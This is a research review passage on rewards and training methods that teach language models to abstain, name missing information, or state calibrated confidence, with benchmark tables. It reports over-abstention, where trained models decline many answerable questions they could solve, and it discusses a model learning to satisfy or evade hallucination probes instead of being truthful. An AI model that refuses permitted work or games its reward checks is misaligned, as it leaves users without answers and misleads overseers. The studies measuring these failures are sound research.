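Stating the penalty for wrong answers in the prompt is a poor substitute for training. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested this with 11 models on 1,273 medical questions, and no model ever abstained, whatever the penalty. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 4.9% to 20.8%, but only when the penalty was 100 points, which makes answering worthwhile only if the model is more than 99% confident.

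### Naming what is missing

If a user asks the file-server agent to delete "the old backup" and it replies "I don't know", the agent has avoided a mistake but hasn't helped much. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) reward a model for abstaining and then identifying the missing information. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 4,600 worked examples, then trained it with GRPO on Shi and colleagues' problems, about 30% of them unanswerable. A small verifier model compared each explanation with a reference. Apart from a separate format reward, the scores were as follows.

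| Output | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | – |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", with the right explanation | −1 | 1 |
| "I don't know", with any other explanation | −1 | 0.3 |

On an answerable question that is too hard for the model, a wrong guess earns 0 and admitting ignorance earns −1. This reward therefore discourages a model from admitting gaps in its own knowledge, although it does train the model to notice flaws in questions. Suppose a model could solve a question half the time if it were answerable. Abstaining then earns a higher expected reward than guessing if the model is more than 60% sure that the question is unanswerable and can name what is missing. The threshold rises to 83% if it cannot name what is missing.

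Liang and colleagues tested several versions of the model on about 2,900 questions.

| Version | Accuracy, answerable | Abstention, answerable | Abstention, unanswerable | Right explanation, unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Original, with five examples in the prompt | 50.4% | 23.2% | 59.2% | 44.4% |
| Imitation only | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% | 37.0% |
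| Reinforcement learning only | 53.3% | 12.5% | 65.1% | 8.5% |
| Both | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |

Abstain-R1 (the version trained with both methods) is more accurate than the original model, so Liang and colleagues say that it preserves performance on answerable questions. But the model in the last row, trained without unanswerable questions, was 10.3 points more accurate than Abstain-R1, mainly because it almost never declined an answerable question. The gap suggests that Abstain-R1 could have solved about half of the answerable questions it declined.

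Adding five examples to the prompt, only one of them unanswerable, raised the original model's abstention rate from 9.4% to 59.2% without changing its weights. The model could evidently already recognize many of the questions as unanswerable. Its initial rate may have been low partly because it had to write "I don't know" in an answer box.

The test questions came largely from the same sources as the training data. On two benchmarks outside the training data, abstention on unanswerable questions rose by only about 10 points, from 30.0% to 40.1% on one and from 82.3% to 91.4% on the other. When Liang and colleagues removed the −1 penalty for needless abstention, the model declined 36.2% of answerable questions and its accuracy fell to 46.1%, below the original model's.

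### Rewards for stated confidence

A model can also answer every question and say how sure it is, leaving the user or developer to decide which answers to trust. In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, An and Xu (2025) have a model write ten answers to each question and mark each one "sure" or "unsure". A smaller language model then groups answers with the same meaning. The model is rewarded for marking an answer "sure" if its group contains at least five of the ten answers, and "unsure" if it contains fewer. If six answers to "What is the capital of Australia?" are Canberra, three are Sydney and one is Melbourne, the model is rewarded for marking the Canberra answers "sure" and the other four "unsure".

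A model's answers can agree with each other and still be wrong. If eight of the ten answers were Sydney, the confidence reward would still favor marking them "sure". An and Xu add a reward for correct answers to discourage this, but it does not change which confidence label gets the higher reward. The method therefore does little for a model that is consistently wrong, which is the case where Ravikumar expects abstention training to fail.

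An and Xu trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on one set of factual questions and tested them on three others, counting "unsure" as an abstention. On all three tests, their method scored higher than every other method they tried on a combined measure of answering known questions and declining unknown ones. However, the models answered a smaller share of questions correctly in every case. On questions people had typed into Google, that share fell from 37.1% to 21.7% for Llama and from 27.6% to 20.4% for Qwen.

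Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, ask for a number instead. The model gives an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1, and the reward is

$$R=z-(q-z)^2,$$

where $z$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. For an answer that is right with probability $p$, the average reward works out to $p^2-(q-p)^2$. The best confidence to state is therefore $q=p$. That leaves $p^2$, which is largest for the answer most likely to be right, so the model gains nothing by choosing a worse answer.

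The logarithmic score, another common penalty for miscalibration, lacks this property because it can reward a model more for a deliberately wrong answer than for an honest one. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right earns $0.5+\ln 0.5$, or about −0.19, on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 earns 0.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B using GRPO with no KL penalty, on questions that came with supporting paragraphs, some of which they had removed. To measure calibration error, they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

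| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy, six other tests | Calibration error, six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Having a model state its confidence gives up much less than having it abstain, because it still answers every question. But good calibration does not guarantee useful abstention. A model that was right 62% of the time and always gave 62% as its confidence would have no calibration error, yet its confidence would not show which answers to withhold. The trained model's confidence ranked a correct answer above a wrong one 69% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Damani and colleagues did not test how well abstaining below a chosen confidence would work.

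### Rewards from a model's own features

Automatic checks work for mathematics and short factual answers, but not for a long biography with dozens of claims. If a model already encodes which of its claims are doubtful, a probe can read this and supply the reward. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tried this with Google's Gemma 3 12B in *Features as Rewards*.

They used Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search to label claims in Gemma's long answers, then trained one probe to locate claims and another to predict which were false. When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma must keep, retract or correct it. Two more probes estimate whether the retraction or correction succeeded, and their scores become the reward. Gemma also scores each response for clarity and relevance, so odd text that happens to score well on the probes still gets little reward.

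The finished system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Only 10 of those 58 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place. Another 13 came from repairing claims that a probe flagged, and 35 came from leaving the repairs in the text, which made the model more careful in the rest of its answer. The system therefore has to keep running the probes after training. Before any repairs, the trained model made about as many claims per answer as the original (63.4 versus 63.6), so it didn't become more accurate by saying less. Its score on the general knowledge test MMLU fell from 69.2% to 67.2%, and changes on nine other tests were about a point or less.

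The probes cost about \$3,800 to run over the first 300 training steps. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost about \$344,000.

The main danger is that the model learns to satisfy the probes instead of telling the truth. Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, so Gemma could not raise its reward just by changing its own activations. It could still have found wording that the probes overrated. But as training went on, Gemini judged more of the repairs successful, which suggests that the model was learning the intended behavior. This check is not fully independent because Gemini also labeled the probes' training data. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that further training might lead the model to evade the probes.

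In the one run tested, the probes chose repairs about equally well when they used the trained model's activations, so the features they rely on had evidently stayed readable.

### How much useful work models give up

*DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tests whether abstention training carries over to a new setting. Its benchmark has 700 answerable and 300 unanswerable questions about the video game *Minecraft*. The unanswerable ones concern features absent from the documents the models could retrieve and, as far as the researchers could tell, from the models' training data. For example, one question is how much protection copper horse armor gives, but the documents cover only leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor.

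One study compared three models trained to abstain with the same models before that training. Two of them, Trust-Align 3B and 7B, had learned to abstain unless the retrieved documents contained the answer, by training on pairs of better and worse replies.

| Model | Correct abstention, unanswerable | Attempted, answerable | Accuracy, answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 35.7% | about 98% | 49.1% |
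| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 43.6% | 22.7% |
| Abstain-R1 | 87.7% | 73.1% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 57.0% | about 96% | 57.9% |
| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7% | 42.7% | 24.5% |

Trust-Align 7B declined more than half of the answerable questions, including many it would have got right. The model it was trained from scored 52.4% on the declined questions, only slightly below its overall 57.9%. Trust-Align had also learned not to answer from memory, which the benchmark allows, but this can explain only a small part of the refusals because retrieval found the relevant passage for 91% of the answerable questions.

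Abstain-R1 used its own prompt, so a fairer comparison is with the original 3-billion-parameter model given the same prompt. That model already abstained correctly on 75.7% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 75.9% of the answerable ones. Training then raised correct abstention by 12 percentage points and lowered attempts by about 3.

Thakur and colleagues conclude that abstention training moves models along the trade-off between abstaining and answering, not beyond it. Their frontier for this trade-off is set by the best results from 40 other combinations of model and thinking mode, many of them using much larger models. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was well below that frontier before training. Gemma 3 27B attempted 98.4% of answerable questions and still abstained correctly on 71.3% of unanswerable ones. A 3-billion-parameter model that reaches the frontier has therefore improved, even though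 it answers fewer questions.

Imitation can cause much worse over-abstention. In one of Wei and colleagues' comparisons, a model learned by imitation to say "I don't know" to factual questions it had failed in all 256 attempts. It then declined 91.3% of grade-school math problems, and its accuracy fell from 83.0% to 2.4%. The model trained with the three-valued reward declined 2.7% of the problems and got 84.6% right.

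### Agents that act over many steps

Search agents can lose caution quickly under an ordinary reward. *EchoSpec* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with Search-R1, a reinforcement learning recipe for search agents, and tested it on questions whose supporting evidence was missing from the document collection. Within 100 training steps, abstention fell from 47% to between 3% and 14% in three runs, a far larger drop than Tülu 3's one or two points.

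More searching can reduce abstention even without training. When Thakur and colleagues let models request up to two more rounds of documents, correct abstention fell from 56.4% to 46.4% on average, while accuracy on answerable questions barely changed. For example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B at first correctly said it had no information on a creature called the Sulfur Cube. After more searches, it found a page on the Magma Cube and answered about that instead.

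*EchoSpec* proposes training agents on altered document collections. Some alterations, such as adding copies of a passage, should leave the answer unchanged, while rewriting or deleting the key evidence should change it. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) lets search agents abstain as a final output and designs the reward around that option. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) lets a model stop at any token for a fixed reward, so it can give up partway through its reasoning. The reference model never uses the stop token, so the paper calculates the KL penalty only from the other tokens.

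Asking a question differs from abstaining because the agent can still finish the task afterwards. Suppose the file-server agent trains with a simulated user who answers questions. If it deletes a backup immediately, it earns $1-(1+c)(1-p)$ on average. If it asks first, at a cost of $k$, and then deletes the right one, it earns $1-k$. Asking therefore pays whenever

$$k<(1+c)(1-p).$$

If two backups are equally likely to be the right one and errors carry no penalty, asking gives a higher expected reward than guessing as long as the deduction for asking is less than 0.5. A reward for success alone could therefore teach an agent to ask, if training includes ambiguous requests and a user who replies. A penalty for errors matters more when the agent should leave the task undone, such as when the only other backup is corrupt.

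Rewards for tool-using agents do not always give credit for stopping when a task cannot be completed. *Bench2Robust* (2026) gives up to 1 point for completing a task and deducts 0.02 for each step beyond the twelfth. Its training includes impossible tasks, but correctly stopping on one earns nothing extra. The paper attributes stopping to separate constraints and to practice on impossible tasks, rather than to the reward.

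Developers can also put the decision to stop outside the model. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) found that agents rarely stop using a source even after judging that it keeps failing, and uses those judgments in a stopping rule. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a proposed checkpoint that blocks a tool call when the instructions, evidence or authority for it are insufficient. Neither approach requires changing the model's weights, so both could help whether the relevant features have eroded or are still present but no longer affect the model's behavior. According to *AgentAbstain*, earlier abstention research mostly used text questions and had no benchmark for tool-using agents whose actions have real side effects. It is still unknown how well the rewards described in this section would prevent an improper deletion.

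### The remedies compared

The results below come from different models and tests, so they give a rough idea of each remedy's effects but do not rank them.

| Remedy | Target | Evidence in language models | Effect on caution | Cost to capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resets | Ability to learn | Liu and colleagues: partial return to pretrained weights | Not measured; could erase it | Large drop until retraining |
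| KL penalty on training prompts | Output probabilities | Shi and colleagues: PPO with a weak penalty | Abstention still fell to near zero | Stronger penalties can limit learning |
| Safety-direction penalty | Activations linked to refusal | Zhu and colleagues: supervised training, two models | Harmful replies returned to about the original rate; abstention not measured | 2 to 4 points on a science test |
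| Unanswerable problems as 10% of training data | Recognizing flawed questions | Shi and colleagues: PPO, four models | Abstention rose from near zero to 75% or more in three models | 3 to 10 points on competition mathematics |
| Self-distillation on one problem | Acting on a recognized flaw | Li and Gu: mainly Qwen3-4B | Correct abstention rose from 47% to 86% | 3.5 points of accuracy |
| Three-valued reward | Guessing | Wei and colleagues: GRPO, two models | Llama abstained on 48.5% of questions from memory, compared with 0% under the ordinary reward | 5.7 points compared with the ordinary reward |
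| Reward for naming missing information | Useful abstention | Liang and colleagues: one 3B model | Abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 9% to 68% | 10 points compared with training without unanswerable questions |
| Semantic-confidence reward | Match between confidence and agreement | An and Xu: GRPO, two models | Better balance of answering and abstaining on new tests | 0.4 to 15 points on new tests |
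| Calibration reward | Accuracy of stated confidence | Damani and colleagues: GRPO, one 7B model | Calibration error of 0.03 instead of 0.37; abstention not measured | About 1 point on the training task |
| Feature-based reward | False claims in long answers | Prasad and colleagues: one 12B model | 10% fewer hallucinations from the model alone, 58% with probes running | 2 points on MMLU |
| Preference training to abstain without documents | Unsupported answers | Thakur and colleagues: tests of Trust-Align 7B | Correct abstention rose from 57% to 90% | 33 points of accuracy |
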